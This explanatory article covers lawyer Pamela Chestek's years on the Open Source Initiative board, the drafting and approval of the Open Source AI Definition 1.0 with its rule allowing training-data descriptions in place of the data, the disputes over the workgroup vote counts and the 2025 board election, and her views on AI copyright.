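# Pamela Chestek and the Open Source AI Definition

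## Who Pamela Chestek is and what the Definition requires

Pamela Chestek is an American lawyer who practises open-source, trademark and copyright law. From April 2019 to March 2025 she sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licences that meet it. On 27 October 2024 the board, with Chestek present, approved a separate standard for artificial intelligence, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 (the Definition), which sets out what a developer must publish before calling an AI system open source. The developer must release the system's code and the numbers it learned in training, but a detailed description of the training data can be enough, and the open-source community split over whether to accept a description in place of the data.

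### Chestek's career and her seat on the board

Chestek worked in-house for Reebok, Progress Software and Red Hat, according to *Pamela Chestek*, her biography on the website of FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference in Brussels. She was senior intellectual property attorney at Red Hat, an open-source software company, from 2008 to 2012, the news site FOSS Force reported. She then started her own practice, Chestek Legal, in Raleigh, North Carolina. She is a board-certified specialist in trademark law, which is useful at an organisation that defends a term it does not own.

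The OSI's member organisations, called affiliates, vote on some of its board seats. In 2019 The Document Foundation, which is behind the office suite LibreOffice, nominated Chestek. She came first of ten candidates with 29 votes, one more than Molly de Blanc of the Debian Project, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2019 OSI Board Election Results* (2019). Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI in 1998, came third with 18 and missed a seat. The votes are advisory, and the board makes the appointments. It appointed Chestek for three years from 1 April 2019, and the affiliates re-elected her in 2022. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board of Directors* lists 31 March 2025 as the end of her second term and gives a limit of six consecutive years for directors. She had reached that limit, which is enough to explain why she left five months after the board approved the Definition.

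Chestek also chaired the License Committee, which reviews new licences for the OSI. The GNOME Foundation, which nominated her in 2022, credited her with adding written summaries of the reasons for and against each candidate licence. In its statement on the OSI's candidate page, *Pamela Chestek*, it also credited her with helping the OSI hire an executive director and change its board from a working one to an advisory one. A nominator's praise is not neutral evidence, but the change to the board matters here because, by the time the OSI drafted the Definition, its staff did the daily work and the directors oversaw it.

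### Why the OSI's use of "open source" carries weight

Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into machine instructions that people find very hard to read or change. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the OSI's list of ten criteria for software, therefore requires a program to come with its source code. The program's licence must let anyone sell the program or give it away, change it and distribute the changed version. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work, so a ban on commercial use or genetic research would disqualify it.

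No law reserves the words "open source" for software that meets these criteria. The OSI once applied to register them as a trademark but let the application lapse after concluding that the US trademark office would almost certainly find the phrase too descriptive. Eric Raymond, then the OSI's president, wrote in the June 1999 announcement that "we must rely on market pressure to protect the concept from abuse" (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source Certification*, 2007).

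The pressure has worked fairly well, because other institutions borrowed the criteria. An Australian government guide of 2005 named the Open Source Initiative (OSI) as the primary arbiter of what counts as open source. The Australian Capital Territory refers to the Open Source Definition in its procurement legislation. The software company Atlassian gives its products free to projects with OSI-approved licences. These examples come from *International Authority & Recognition* (2015), an index that the OSI compiled to show its own standing, but it quotes the documents. In cases like these the criteria do bind people, through the statute or contract that adopts them.

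The OSI has also overstated its support from the courts. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had advertised their version of the Neo4j database as "free and open source". The OSI's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* presented this as confirmation that the phrase is a term of art for software under a specific type of licence. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2022), in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*, replied that neither court had mentioned the OSI and that the appeals ruling set no precedent. Both sides had agreed to argue a narrower point, whether the defendants could remove a restriction from the database's licence. The passages he quotes from the rulings support his account.

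The label may come to matter more directly for AI. The European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI, but lawmakers struggled to define which systems qualify, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

### Training data, parameters and training code

Current AI models have three main components. The training data is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as web pages, photographs or medical scans. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns an input into an output; a large language model has billions of them. The training code is the program that sets those numbers. For a language model, it takes a passage from the data, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right word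 more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection. After training, the model can run without the data.

A developer can release some components and keep others back. Companies that offer closed models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, release none of the three. The developer of an open-weight model publishes only the parameters, and users can run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that people still can't study such a model fully. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which published the full training data and snapshots taken during training. Researchers inserted new facts into the data and watched how the model memorised or forgot them, which they could not have done with the parameters alone.

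### The four freedoms and the missing source code

The Definition starts from four freedoms, which the OSI took from the Free Software Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The Definition makes access to the "preferred form" for modification a precondition of these freedoms, because someone with the legal right to modify a program can do little with only the compiled file.

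The idea predates the AI debate. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". All Things Open, a conference that also publishes articles, compared this wording with the OSI's approach. The preferred form is easy to identify for ordinary software because a programmer edits the source and compiles it again. The parameters that determine a trained model's output come from a training run rather than a programmer, and no engineer can read through a billion numbers and find the one responsible for a wrong answer.

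What an engineer needs to modify a model depends on the change. If a model gives rude replies, the engineer can fine-tune it, which means training the existing parameters a little further on thousands of polite replies. This doesn't require the original data. If the engineer wants a model that never learned from a particular website, the cleanest way is to remove that site's pages and train again from the start, which requires the training code and the rest of the data, or something close to it. So the parameters serve as source code for the first change, while the data and training code do for the second.

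In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative says that training data cannot simply be equated with source code. It accepts that the data is important for studying a model, but says practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify one.

### The three required elements

The Open Source Initiative's board minutes (2024) contain the full text of the Definition. Version 1.0 is still current, although the OSI began gathering views on the Definition's future in October 2026, at small meetings it advertises in *Open Source AI Salons* (Open Source Initiative, 2026). For a machine-learning system, the preferred form has three elements, and a developer must supply all of them.

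**Data information** is a description of the training data detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". A skilled person, in the legal sense the OSI intends, is someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the job. The data information must include:

1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how people labelled, processed and filtered it;
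2. a list of all the publicly available training data, and where to get it;
3. a list of all the training data that third parties can supply, and where to get it, even if they charge a fee.

**Code** means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data. It must carry an OSI-approved licence. The Open Source Definition never required developers to release their compilers, but the OSI says training code is different because it is not standardised the way compilers are.

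Parameters must be available under OSI-approved "terms". The drafters avoided the word "licence" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers parameters, and a licence may be the wrong legal instrument.

The Definition allows a developer to require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, as some software licences do. Its requirements also apply to parts of a system. Anyone who offers "open source weights" must supply the data information and the code used to derive them, so parameters released alone do not meet the Definition, however permissive their licence.

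### Four kinds of data

In its FAQ, the OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets people do with it. The Definition itself does not set out these classes, and its duties differ slightly from those in the FAQ.

| Kind of data | What it is | Duty in the Definition's text | Duty in the OSI's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, change and reshare it | Describe it; if publicly available, list it and say where to get it | Share the data itself |
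| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Describe it, list it and say where to get it | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | A third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Describe it, list it and say where to get it | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot pass it on, for example because it identifies patients | Describe it completely | Describe it in enough detail for others to build a similar dataset |

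The FAQ and the text that the board approved conflict on the first row. According to the FAQ, open data "must be shared", but the approved text requires only a description and, for publicly available data, a listing. Later summaries do not resolve the conflict. In its 2025 report, the OSI asked for the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution is impossible. In September 2026 it asked for the data or a detailed account of it, which seems to leave the choice to the developer. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, call for the dataset itself "when allowed".

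The approved text is the standard, and its wording makes a pointer to an open dataset enough. Often this makes little practical difference, since anyone can follow the pointer. The difference is large when a developer holds data that it could lawfully publish but never has, because the Definition, read literally, lets that developer describe the data without releasing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a language model to write hospital discharge letters. The Definition requires it to publish the model's parameters, code and data information. Critics want every dataset used in training to be available too. The Open Source Initiative recorded that objection without comment in its report on the drafting of the Definition.

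The largest source is a crawl of 40 million public web pages, which the company's filters cut to 25 million. Most of this is public data, which anyone could read but the company has no right to republish. Under the Definition, the company must explain how it chose and filtered the pages, and list them with their addresses. Anyone who rebuilds the collection a year later will find some pages gone, a weakness the OSI acknowledges. Full data release would require the company to publish the stored text of all 25 million pages.

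The company also paid a publisher for access to an archive of two million news articles. The archive is obtainable data, so the company must name it, describe which articles it used and how it prepared them, and say where to buy access. Anyone who wants to repeat the training pays the publisher's fee. Under full data release, the company would have to make the articles themselves available, which it could lawfully do only with the publisher's permission.

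Finally, a hospital let the company train on 300,000 old discharge letters but forbade it to pass them on. The letters are unshareable, so the company does not publish them, but it must disclose where they came from, what period and kinds of patient they cover, how it selected them, how it removed names and how doctors labelled them. A second hospital could then assemble records with the same structure from its own patients, which is the use the OSI has in mind. If the Definition required full data release, the company would have to publish the letters, train without them, or stop calling the model open source.

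An outsider who follows the company's data information will therefore train on fewer web pages, the same articles and data from different patients, and will produce a different model. The Definition allows for this by requiring only a "substantially equivalent" system, but it doesn't specify how close the two must be.

The dispute is over whether developers who publish the code, the parameters and the data information have given users the preferred form for modification. The OSI's board decided in October 2024 that they have, but critics say users must be able to get the training data itself.

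## How the Definition was drafted and how Chestek voted

A consultation that the OSI called a co-design process produced the rule that lets a developer describe its training data instead of releasing it. The OSI had planned to finish in 2025, but the organisations it approached in early 2023 thought that was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning in the meantime and that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024.

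Mer Joyce of Do Big Good, a co-design firm the Open Source Initiative (OSI) hired, ran most of the process, with more than 50 volunteers. Chestek had taken part in the OSI's first podcasts and panels on AI in 2022, but the OSI's report on the drafting does not list her among the workgroup members, system reviewers or data-workshop participants. Her documented involvement in 2024 was as a director.

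### The workgroup votes

By the start of 2024 the discussion had stuck on data. The organisers tried to get past this with a narrower question: which components does a person need in order to use, study, modify or share a particular AI system? Four small groups each took one system and voted in February:

- Llama 2, a language model from Meta with a restrictive licence
- BLOOM, a language model from an open-science project, also with a restrictive licence
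- Pythia, a set of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, with a permissive licence
- OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision library

Members voted on each component separately for each of the four freedoms, so one person could give the same component up to four votes. The organisers added up the votes from all the groups, compared each component's total with the average, and sorted the components into five bands. *Report on working group recommendations* (2024) lists model parameters, model architecture and the code for training and running the model as "required", and the code for preparing the data as "likely required". Training datasets were in the third band, "maybe required", along with testing datasets, usage documentation and research papers.

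The next draft, version 0.0.6, kept the first two bands and dropped the rest, including the training datasets. An organiser wrote on the OSI's forum at the time that the votes fell sharply after data-preparation code, which made it "a reasonable place to draw the line". In a later report, the OSI called the line arbitrary and said the organisers drew it to test whether a Definition that did not require the training dataset would still admit Pythia and exclude Llama and other systems that were clearly not open source. Pythia mattered because its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. Checking a draft against clear cases is a reasonable way to write a definition, but it means that the votes alone did not settle the data rule, since the organisers also considered which systems they expected it to admit.

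### The dispute over the count

The first objections were to the choice of systems. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, asked why the OSI was spending time on models whose licences could never qualify. Another participant, who opposed any requirement for open data, agreed with Fontana and suggested adding a model from the French company Mistral. The organisers replied that licences were irrelevant at this stage and that the votes had come out much the same for all four systems. The votes for training datasets did differ, however. The BLOOM group gave them 11 votes and the Llama 2 group gave them 3, though the OSI lists eight members for each group.

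In September 2024, Sam Johnston showed a more serious problem in the forum thread *We heard you* (2024). Members of the Llama 2 group had been able to vote −1 as well as +1, which the other three groups could not do. Because the organisers added the groups' votes together, a −1 from the Llama 2 group cancelled another group's +1 for the same component. Johnston was working on an open-source AI project for Kwaai, a volunteer research lab, and wanted the Definition to require training data.

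He recounted without the negative votes. Training datasets then had 28 votes, 21 of them from the BLOOM and OpenCV groups. More than half of the 28 were for the freedom to study a system, and only six were for the freedom to modify it. Data-preparation code had 35, so the drop the organisers had pointed to was much less steep.

It is less clear how much the recount helps the critics. Training datasets got more votes than "training, validation and testing code", a row with 25 votes that the OSI classed as required. But separate rows held another 21 votes for the same kinds of code, and adding them puts code ahead. Johnston also ran a clustering algorithm, which sorts numbers into however many groups the user chooses. With two groups, training datasets fell on the "yes" side, but so did research papers. With three, training datasets fell in the middle. He preferred two groups because a component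 is either required or not, which is reasonable, but the result depends on that choice.

Johnston also pointed out that the Llama 2 group included two Meta employees. By his count, one of them, a lawyer, voted against requiring data every time. But corporate capture doesn't fully explain his figures, because 49 of the 92 negative votes on all components came from one academic, Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris.

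Nick Vidal, an OSI staff member, wrote in *We heard you* that Johnston's analysis was correct, that the −1 votes should have counted as zero, and that the OSI apologised. Joyce explained that she and her colleagues had dropped the negative option after the first group because it made voting too complicated. The OSI said in a later report that it had recounted without the negative votes and got "the same results". This is consistent with the apology if training datasets gained votes but stayed in the "maybe" band, but the report doesn't give the new totals, so readers can't check.

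In a longer post, *The Missing Third Leg* (2024), Johnston argued that the OSI had decided the matter before anyone voted. His best evidence is that a speaker at the first public online meeting, in January 2024, was already asking whether "a detailed description of what went into it" might be enough, but that question doesn't show that the OSI had made a decision. He also had a language model search transcripts of all 18 meetings for signs of predetermined positions, and a search with that instruction is likely to find some.

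Other critics said that the selection of volunteers was biased and that voting was the wrong way to settle a technical question. The OSI replied that it gave everyone who volunteered a role, and that it meant the votes only as a signal of priorities, which the public could criticise afterwards. It accepted that the fast pace had sometimes hindered consensus. Some companies complained that they had no time to agree on an official position.

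### The review of 13 systems

From the spring of 2024 volunteers tested the drafts on 13 AI systems whose developers described them as open. The OSI published these outcomes:

| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

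The table doesn't quite match the list of reviews. Arctic, OpenCV and Viking are on the list but have no published outcome, and StarCoder2 has an outcome but no named reviewer. LLM360 certified its own models.

Most of the reviewers could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. Joyce described the difficulties in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024). People who had built or advised on the first four systems had helped the reviewers. The reviewers had no such help with the next seven, and a single component could be spread across several code repositories, technical reports and blog posts. Two Google employees who reviewed OLMo did not feel equipped to judge whether the terms on anything other than software met the OSI's standard. The organisers put Mixtral in the failed group because an outside list of language models showed that its data-preparation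 code had no OSI-approved licence.

The reviews also left the central claim of the data rule untested. A participant asked whether anyone had rebuilt a model from the required components, and suggested that even a toy example would help. The reply was that the reviews were supposed to confirm that the listed components were enough for a skilled person to rebuild a model, but that nobody could "properly test the hypothesis" if expert volunteers couldn't find the components. Joyce later reported that the work had made little further progress without the systems' developers. The OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licences and not try to certify individual AI systems.

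So the table is decent evidence that the draft separated the systems the OSI regarded as open from the others, but it is not evidence that a description of the data can substitute for the data.

### Chestek's votes in 2024

The OSI's board minutes are short. They usually name the directors who proposed and seconded a motion and anyone who abstained or opposed it, then record that all the others approved.

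A committee to look after the Definition was first discussed in February 2024. On 15 March the board approved a charter for the committee. Carlo Piana proposed the motion, Anne-Marie Scott seconded it, and all eight directors present, including Chestek, approved it, according to the Open Source Initiative's minutes of the meeting. Version 0.0.6, the draft without the training datasets, had already been released.

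On 21 June 2024, Thierry Carrez, the board's vice-chair, proposed requiring the staff and the AI Committee to produce a definition in time for the October meeting in Raleigh. The definition had to have the support of stakeholders, including companies that deploy AI, people who use it and people affected by its decisions. It also had to provide positive examples of AI systems and be "rooted in current practice". According to the Open Source Initiative's minutes, Chestek abstained, and Josh Berkus and Aeva Black opposed the motion. The other eight directors present carried it.

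The minutes record no reason for any of the three positions. The motion does not mention training data, so Chestek's abstention cannot count as a vote for or against the data rule. The motion did make it harder to propose a definition that no existing system met, because such a definition would have had no positive examples.

In August the board discussed what it would need before approving a final text. On 20 September 2024, Justin Colannino, a Microsoft lawyer who had also been in the Pythia workgroup, proposed Sayeed Choudhury as chair of the AI Committee and Chestek and Piana as the board's representatives on it. Chestek seconded the motion and all the others approved, according to the Open Source Initiative's minutes. The motion also let the committee change its own charter and membership to suit the "maintenance needs" of the Definition. Chestek's appointment is weak evidence that she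 shaped the text, because it came five weeks before the final vote, when the draft had already reached version 0.0.9.

The board met in Raleigh on the morning of 27 October, with nine directors attending. According to the Open Source Initiative's minutes, Piana proposed adopting version 1.0, Tracy Hinds seconded, and all the others approved, including Chestek. Neither of the opponents from June took part, because Black had left the board and Berkus was absent. Catharina Maracke was also absent. In the resolution, the board noted that community members had assessed whether systems that met the Definition gave people the four freedoms, but did not mention that most of the reviewers had been unable to finish.

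Berkus and Maracke abstained in November when the board approved the October minutes. This was probably routine, since Carrez and Colannino, who missed the November meeting, abstained on its minutes.

These minutes do not record who wrote which clause of the Definition. Chestek's October vote shows that she accepted the text as a whole, but not that she favoured the data rule or had dropped whatever reservation led her to abstain in June. Her remarks after the vote are better evidence of what she thought.

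### What became of the AI Committee

After the vote, the OSI said that the AI Committee would follow how developers used the Definition and suggest revisions every quarter. According to the OSI's minutes of 21 February 2025, the board discussed the fact that the committee "has not yet started". Berkus proposed abolishing it and drawing up a plan for advisory boards instead. Chris Aniszczyk seconded the proposal, and all the others approved it. Chestek was present and also reported that the License Committee had received its first AI licences for review.

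An AI committee of some kind existed earlier. The board heard an update from an "AI License Committee" in May 2024, and the June motion gave the AI committee work to do. Presumably the committee had not yet started in its September form, with Chestek as a member. There is no record that she worked on the Definition during her five months as a board representative.

She stayed involved with licences. In April 2025 the board invited her to join the License Committee as an outside member, and she appears on the committee list in the Open Source Initiative's minutes of 16 May 2025. The list includes no AI committee. In April the board also asked for a plan for version 2.0 of the Definition. A proposal in September included an advisory council on AI and data, but the directors postponed it until they had hired a new executive director, according to the minutes of 18 September 2025.

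### The end of Chestek's term and the 2025 election

Berkus took over from Chestek as chair of the License Committee in January 2025, when her final term was about to end. At her last meeting, on 21 March, the board thanked her for her licensing work and for helping to turn the OSI from a volunteer body into one with professional staff. She abstained from the vote, according to the OSI's minutes of the meeting.

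Three seats were open that month: Chestek's, Piana's and the one Black had left. Some candidates campaigned against the Definition. Fontana, who had questioned the choice of systems a year earlier, ran on a joint platform with Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. The most significant of their four proposals was to repeal the Definition, according to a petition that FOSS Force quoted. A third opponent, Luke Faraone, ran for a seat chosen by individual members to avoid splitting the vote with Kuhn, who was running for one chosen by the affiliates. Faraone filed late, which led to a separate dispute.

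Kuhn and Fontana also wanted to change the agreement that every OSI director signs. FOSS Force reported that directors had to support the board's positions in public, even those they had argued against internally. Directors elected on a platform of repealing the Definition would have had to defend it in public until they persuaded their colleagues.

After voting closed but before the results came out, the OSI told candidates to sign the agreement within 47 hours. Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, objected that the OSI had never done this before, and that Fontana had confirmed at the candidates' orientation that they need not sign. Both men returned signed copies with some of the wording struck out. But Hinds, by then the OSI's chair, told Open Source Watch in *Open Source Initiative Election* that the two had refused to sign and so "decided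 to make themselves ineligible". She said that the agreement had existed in the same form for five years and that no earlier candidate had announced that they would not sign it. The OSI also excluded a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, who signed after the deadline.

The board held a special meeting on 20 March 2025 to make the appointments. It resolved to follow the polls "after excluding the names of the candidates" who had not signed in time. It then appointed Piana and Ruth Suehle to the affiliates' seats and McCoy Smith to the individual members' seat. Chestek was among the ten directors present. The Open Source Initiative's minutes of the meeting record no votes against either motion and no abstentions, although Piana left the room while the board voted on his seat.

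The affiliates had cast 48 ballots and the individual members 159, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025). Voters ranked the candidates, and the OSI removed the three names before counting the ballots. It published no count that included them, so nobody outside the organisation can tell whether Kuhn or Fontana would have won.

The OSI gave the unsigned agreement as its reason, and nothing in its minutes shows that it removed anyone for opposing the Definition. But the two issues are hard to separate, because the agreement would have restricted how an elected opponent could speak about the Definition. The OSI was also responsible for the timing. In April the board accepted that it should have checked candidates' eligibility before voting began, and said it would ask future candidates to sign a candidate agreement when they were nominated.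 It also said the election and the drafting of the Definition had both shown that supporters needed better ways to reach the board.

The OSI held no such election in 2026. In January, the board decided not to hold one that spring and to review how it chooses directors, with only Berkus opposed (Open Source Initiative, *2026-01-16 Board Meeting*, 2026). Deb Bryant, the interim executive director, had argued that the OSI did not have enough staff to run a vote and that public elections had not made the board more representative.

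## What Chestek has said about AI, copyright and the Definition

The board minutes record Chestek's votes but not her reasons. She discussed her views on AI and copyright in August 2022 in *Copyright, Selfie Monkeys and the Hand of God*, the first episode of an Open Source Initiative (OSI) podcast, and again that October on a four-person panel. The OSI had not yet started drafting the Definition, so she gave no opinion on data information in either discussion. She spoke about the Definition two days after the board approved it.

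### Why a trained model may have no copyright

Chestek specified that she was talking only about US law, which protects a work only if a human created it. Her best-known example was a selfie that a monkey took with a photographer's camera. She said the US Copyright Office refused to register it, and that the law gave the same treatment to a text whose writer credited it to the Holy Spirit.

Using a machine does not rule out copyright protection, and Chestek pointed out that she makes pictures with drawing software herself. According to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, she read out the Copyright Office's 1966 test, which is whether a person conceived the work, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or the machine did. She expected machine learning to cause disputes over where the line between the two falls.

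The work must also be creative. The US Supreme Court has rejected the "sweat of the brow" argument, that hard work alone earns protection. "No matter how hard you work on it, that doesn't make it copyrightable," Chestek said. The rule matters for AI because developers spend so much time and money on training.

Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, asked Chestek to apply this to SpamAssassin, a program that filters email. A user gives it examples of wanted mail and spam, and it builds a model for telling them apart. Chestek thought that the people who wrote the program had made the creative choices and had copyright in the program, but that the model was probably unprotected because the software had derived it from the data.

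She then gave the argument she would make for the other side, "as an aggressive lawyer". US law can protect a creative selection of material, even if the person who selected it owns none of it. An editor who publishes every poem by one poet has made no creative choice, but one who picks only the poems about sadness and arranges them from happiest to saddest may have. A developer could similarly argue that choosing the training emails was creative and that the model is therefore partly a human work. Chestek did not know whether a court would accept this.

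The argument looks weak for a large language model. A developer that trains on most of the public web is closer to the editor of the complete poems, although filtering the pages involves some choices. Chestek raised a further difficulty at the October panel, which the Open Source Initiative transcribed in *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*. Copyright in a collection of facts such as weather readings is "very thin". It covers only how someone assembled the data, and training takes that assembly apart.

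When an audience member asked about parameters, Chestek said she was inclined to think copyright did not cover them, though she had "no idea" what courts would decide. Danish Contractor, an AI researcher who chaired a group that writes licences for responsible AI, disagreed. He said that a developer thinks hard about the model's architecture, the data and the length of training, and that researchers had been licensing models for years as if copyright applied. The choices he listed might help to show creativity, but the effort would not, and attaching licences to models does not create copyright in them.

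### What open source would gain and lose

An open-source licence works because the developer owns a copyright and can attach conditions to the permission to copy. Chestek called such licences "a hack on copyright", which people may have needed only because copyright covered software. If copyright doesn't cover models, anyone who gets hold of one can use and change it without permission, and she suggested that this might be "a great outcome for us".

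Without copyright, the publisher of a model has less control over what others do with it. Copyleft licences use copyright to let people change a program on condition that they share the changed version under the same terms. Without that condition, a company could take a published model, improve it and keep the improvements to itself. The publisher could try to impose the condition by contract, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

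The absence of copyright would not make anyone publish a model either. Chestek compared AI companies to museums, which often own no copyright in their paintings but can forbid photography as a condition of entry. A company can likewise keep a model on its own servers and charge for access. Weak copyright might encourage this, since a company that published its parameters would have little legal control over them afterwards.

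Developers often attach a licence when they are unsure whether copyright applies, to make users' legal position clear. Chestek saw a disadvantage in this, because each licence amounts to a public statement that somebody owns the material, and if everything carries one, people will assume that less is free for all to use. In October she was more favourable to licences on datasets, calling them "the safest thing to do" while the law was unclear, because users could rely on the permission in court. With parameters, she wanted to know why the developer had added the licence, since it might be a good-faith attempt at clarity or an attempt to claim an exclusive right that the law would not support.

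### Permission for the training data

Chestek told Maffulli that she found the datasets "more troubling" than the models. Some of the people she dealt with planned to train their own models, so they needed data but had little use for other people's models. Photographs and many other training materials have copyright owners, and she didn't know whether those owners had agreed to the use of their work in training. If they hadn't, she asked, "does that taint my model?"

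Chestek considered someone who downloads a finished model under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence. She asked whether training had "sanitized" the model enough for that person to use it safely without knowing what went into it. She had no answer, and said, "I can't get past the dataset."

By October one of her clients had heard a speaker from IBM say that training was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Chestek replied "not so quick", and told the panel that she would not assure a client that it was safe to build a business on that. She said people learn whether something is fair use only at the end of a lawsuit, and that Google and Oracle had spent a hundred million dollars to find out.

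Chestek could, however, see the value of denying copyright owners a say over training, and thought fair use might turn out to be the right way to do it. Training needs a reliable dataset, and she doubted that volunteered material would always provide one. She wondered whether GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, would be well trained if it learned only from open-source code.

The Definition deals with part of the worry she had in 2022. Data information lets a user look for doubtful sources, but the Definition does not require the developer to have had the owners' permission. Even full data release, which would let a user inspect the works themselves, would not show whether the owners had agreed.

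### Harmful uses

Maffulli also mentioned AI systems that help decide whether someone gets out of jail. Chestek said that a big part of her wished the OSI could say that models built on flawed data are inconsistent with its beliefs. But the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination between uses, and she thought the question of good and evil was "insoluble". She had always said that open-source software could be used for evil, and she saw no way "to draw a different line for models".

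At the panel, Contractor argued that developers should prohibit the harmful uses they could foresee, as BLOOM's developers had done, because they could not test or repair a machine-learning model as reliably as ordinary software. Chestek objected that a licence's strength depends on the licensor's willingness to sue, and said that violations of the GNU General Public License were common but enforcement was rare. She was also frightened by the idea of one private body deciding which uses were acceptable: "imagine that it was, say Oracle", or a religious organisation. She thought people might fear a government more than a licensor, but she didn't trust the US government to act in everyone's interest.

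The Definition matches the position Chestek took in 2022. It requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose", so BLOOM needed a different licence to pass the OSI's review.

### The clause on parameters

The Definition requires approved terms for parameters, but these need not be a licence. The final text from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adds that parameters "may be free by their nature", or that "a license or other legal instrument may be required to ensure their freedom". The OSI expects it to become clearer which is true as courts hear more cases.

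The Open Source Initiative changed this wording shortly before the vote. In the first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, a footnote said that the document took no stance on whether parameters required a licence or whether anyone could legally control them after release. In the second candidate, the Initiative replaced the footnote with a paragraph in the main text, which the final version kept. The paragraph is just as neutral about the law, but it also states the aim that parameters should be "freely available to all" by whatever legal route.

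All of this fits what Chestek said in 2022. She was sure that copyright covered the code people write, doubted that it covered parameters, and expected the courts to decide. Requiring a licence for parameters would also have implied that somebody owns them, which was her objection to licensing everything. But there is no evidence that she wrote the clause or asked for it. Several other lawyers worked on the Definition, and the question was common enough that an audience member raised it at the 2022 panel.

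### What US courts have decided since

Chestek's starting point about human authors has held up. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The case was about a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, so the ruling stands, but it does not settle how much a person must contribute when a machine does some of the work. *Who Owns What Technology Creates?* (Boderone and Stein, 2026) says the line between human and machine authorship "sounds straightforward but is anything but". The ruling makes copyright in parameters less likely, but a developer could still argue that people's choices shaped them.

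The question now also affects ordinary software, because language models write so much of it. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) warns developers that free-software licences depend on copyright, so they need to know whether it covers model-generated code. If it does not, developers lose control of that code, as Chestek described for models.

Whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission is less settled. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on language models trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge found that the training was fair use but treated the company's library of pirated copies separately. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge ruled for Meta. Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

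The first appeals court to consider the issue ruled for the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points in a court's opinion. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross, which was building a competitor to Westlaw, had not made fair use of them.

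Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, read the decision as a threat to the companies behind chatbots and image generators. Madigan wrote for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that the overall question was still open as of 5 November 2026. Chestek's caution in 2022 was justified and would still be sensible advice.

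None of these rulings settles whether a model's training data has tainted it for someone who downloads it. The law professor Mark Lemley expects lawsuits over a related point, according to *Legal Risks with GenAI with Professor Mark Lemley*. Some models can reproduce long passages of a book, so a copyright owner could argue that the model is itself a copy and that distributing it is infringement. Adrin Jalali, a machine-learning engineer on the 2022 panel, had similarly called very large models "in effect a database". If courts accept the argument, open models will be affected most, because their developers release the parameters to everyone. The MIT licence in Chestek's example would not help, since a developer cannot license rights that belong to the book's author.

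### The question session of 29 October 2024

The OSI's directors took questions at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh on 29 October 2024, the day after the Definition's release. About 30 people came, according to *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024). Nithya Ruff, who ran the open-source office at Amazon's cloud business, said not everyone agreed with the Definition and asked how the community could move forward.

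Chestek replied that "nobody disagrees about the principles" and that people differed over implementation. She said the OSI had tried to define what it considered open at that moment, and that the implementation was "the piece of it that we know is going to change". Two years later, the implementation has not changed. She hoped people would come together once the industry was more stable. She called it a "wild experience" to do this work at the peak of a hype cycle, while governments were regulating the industry.

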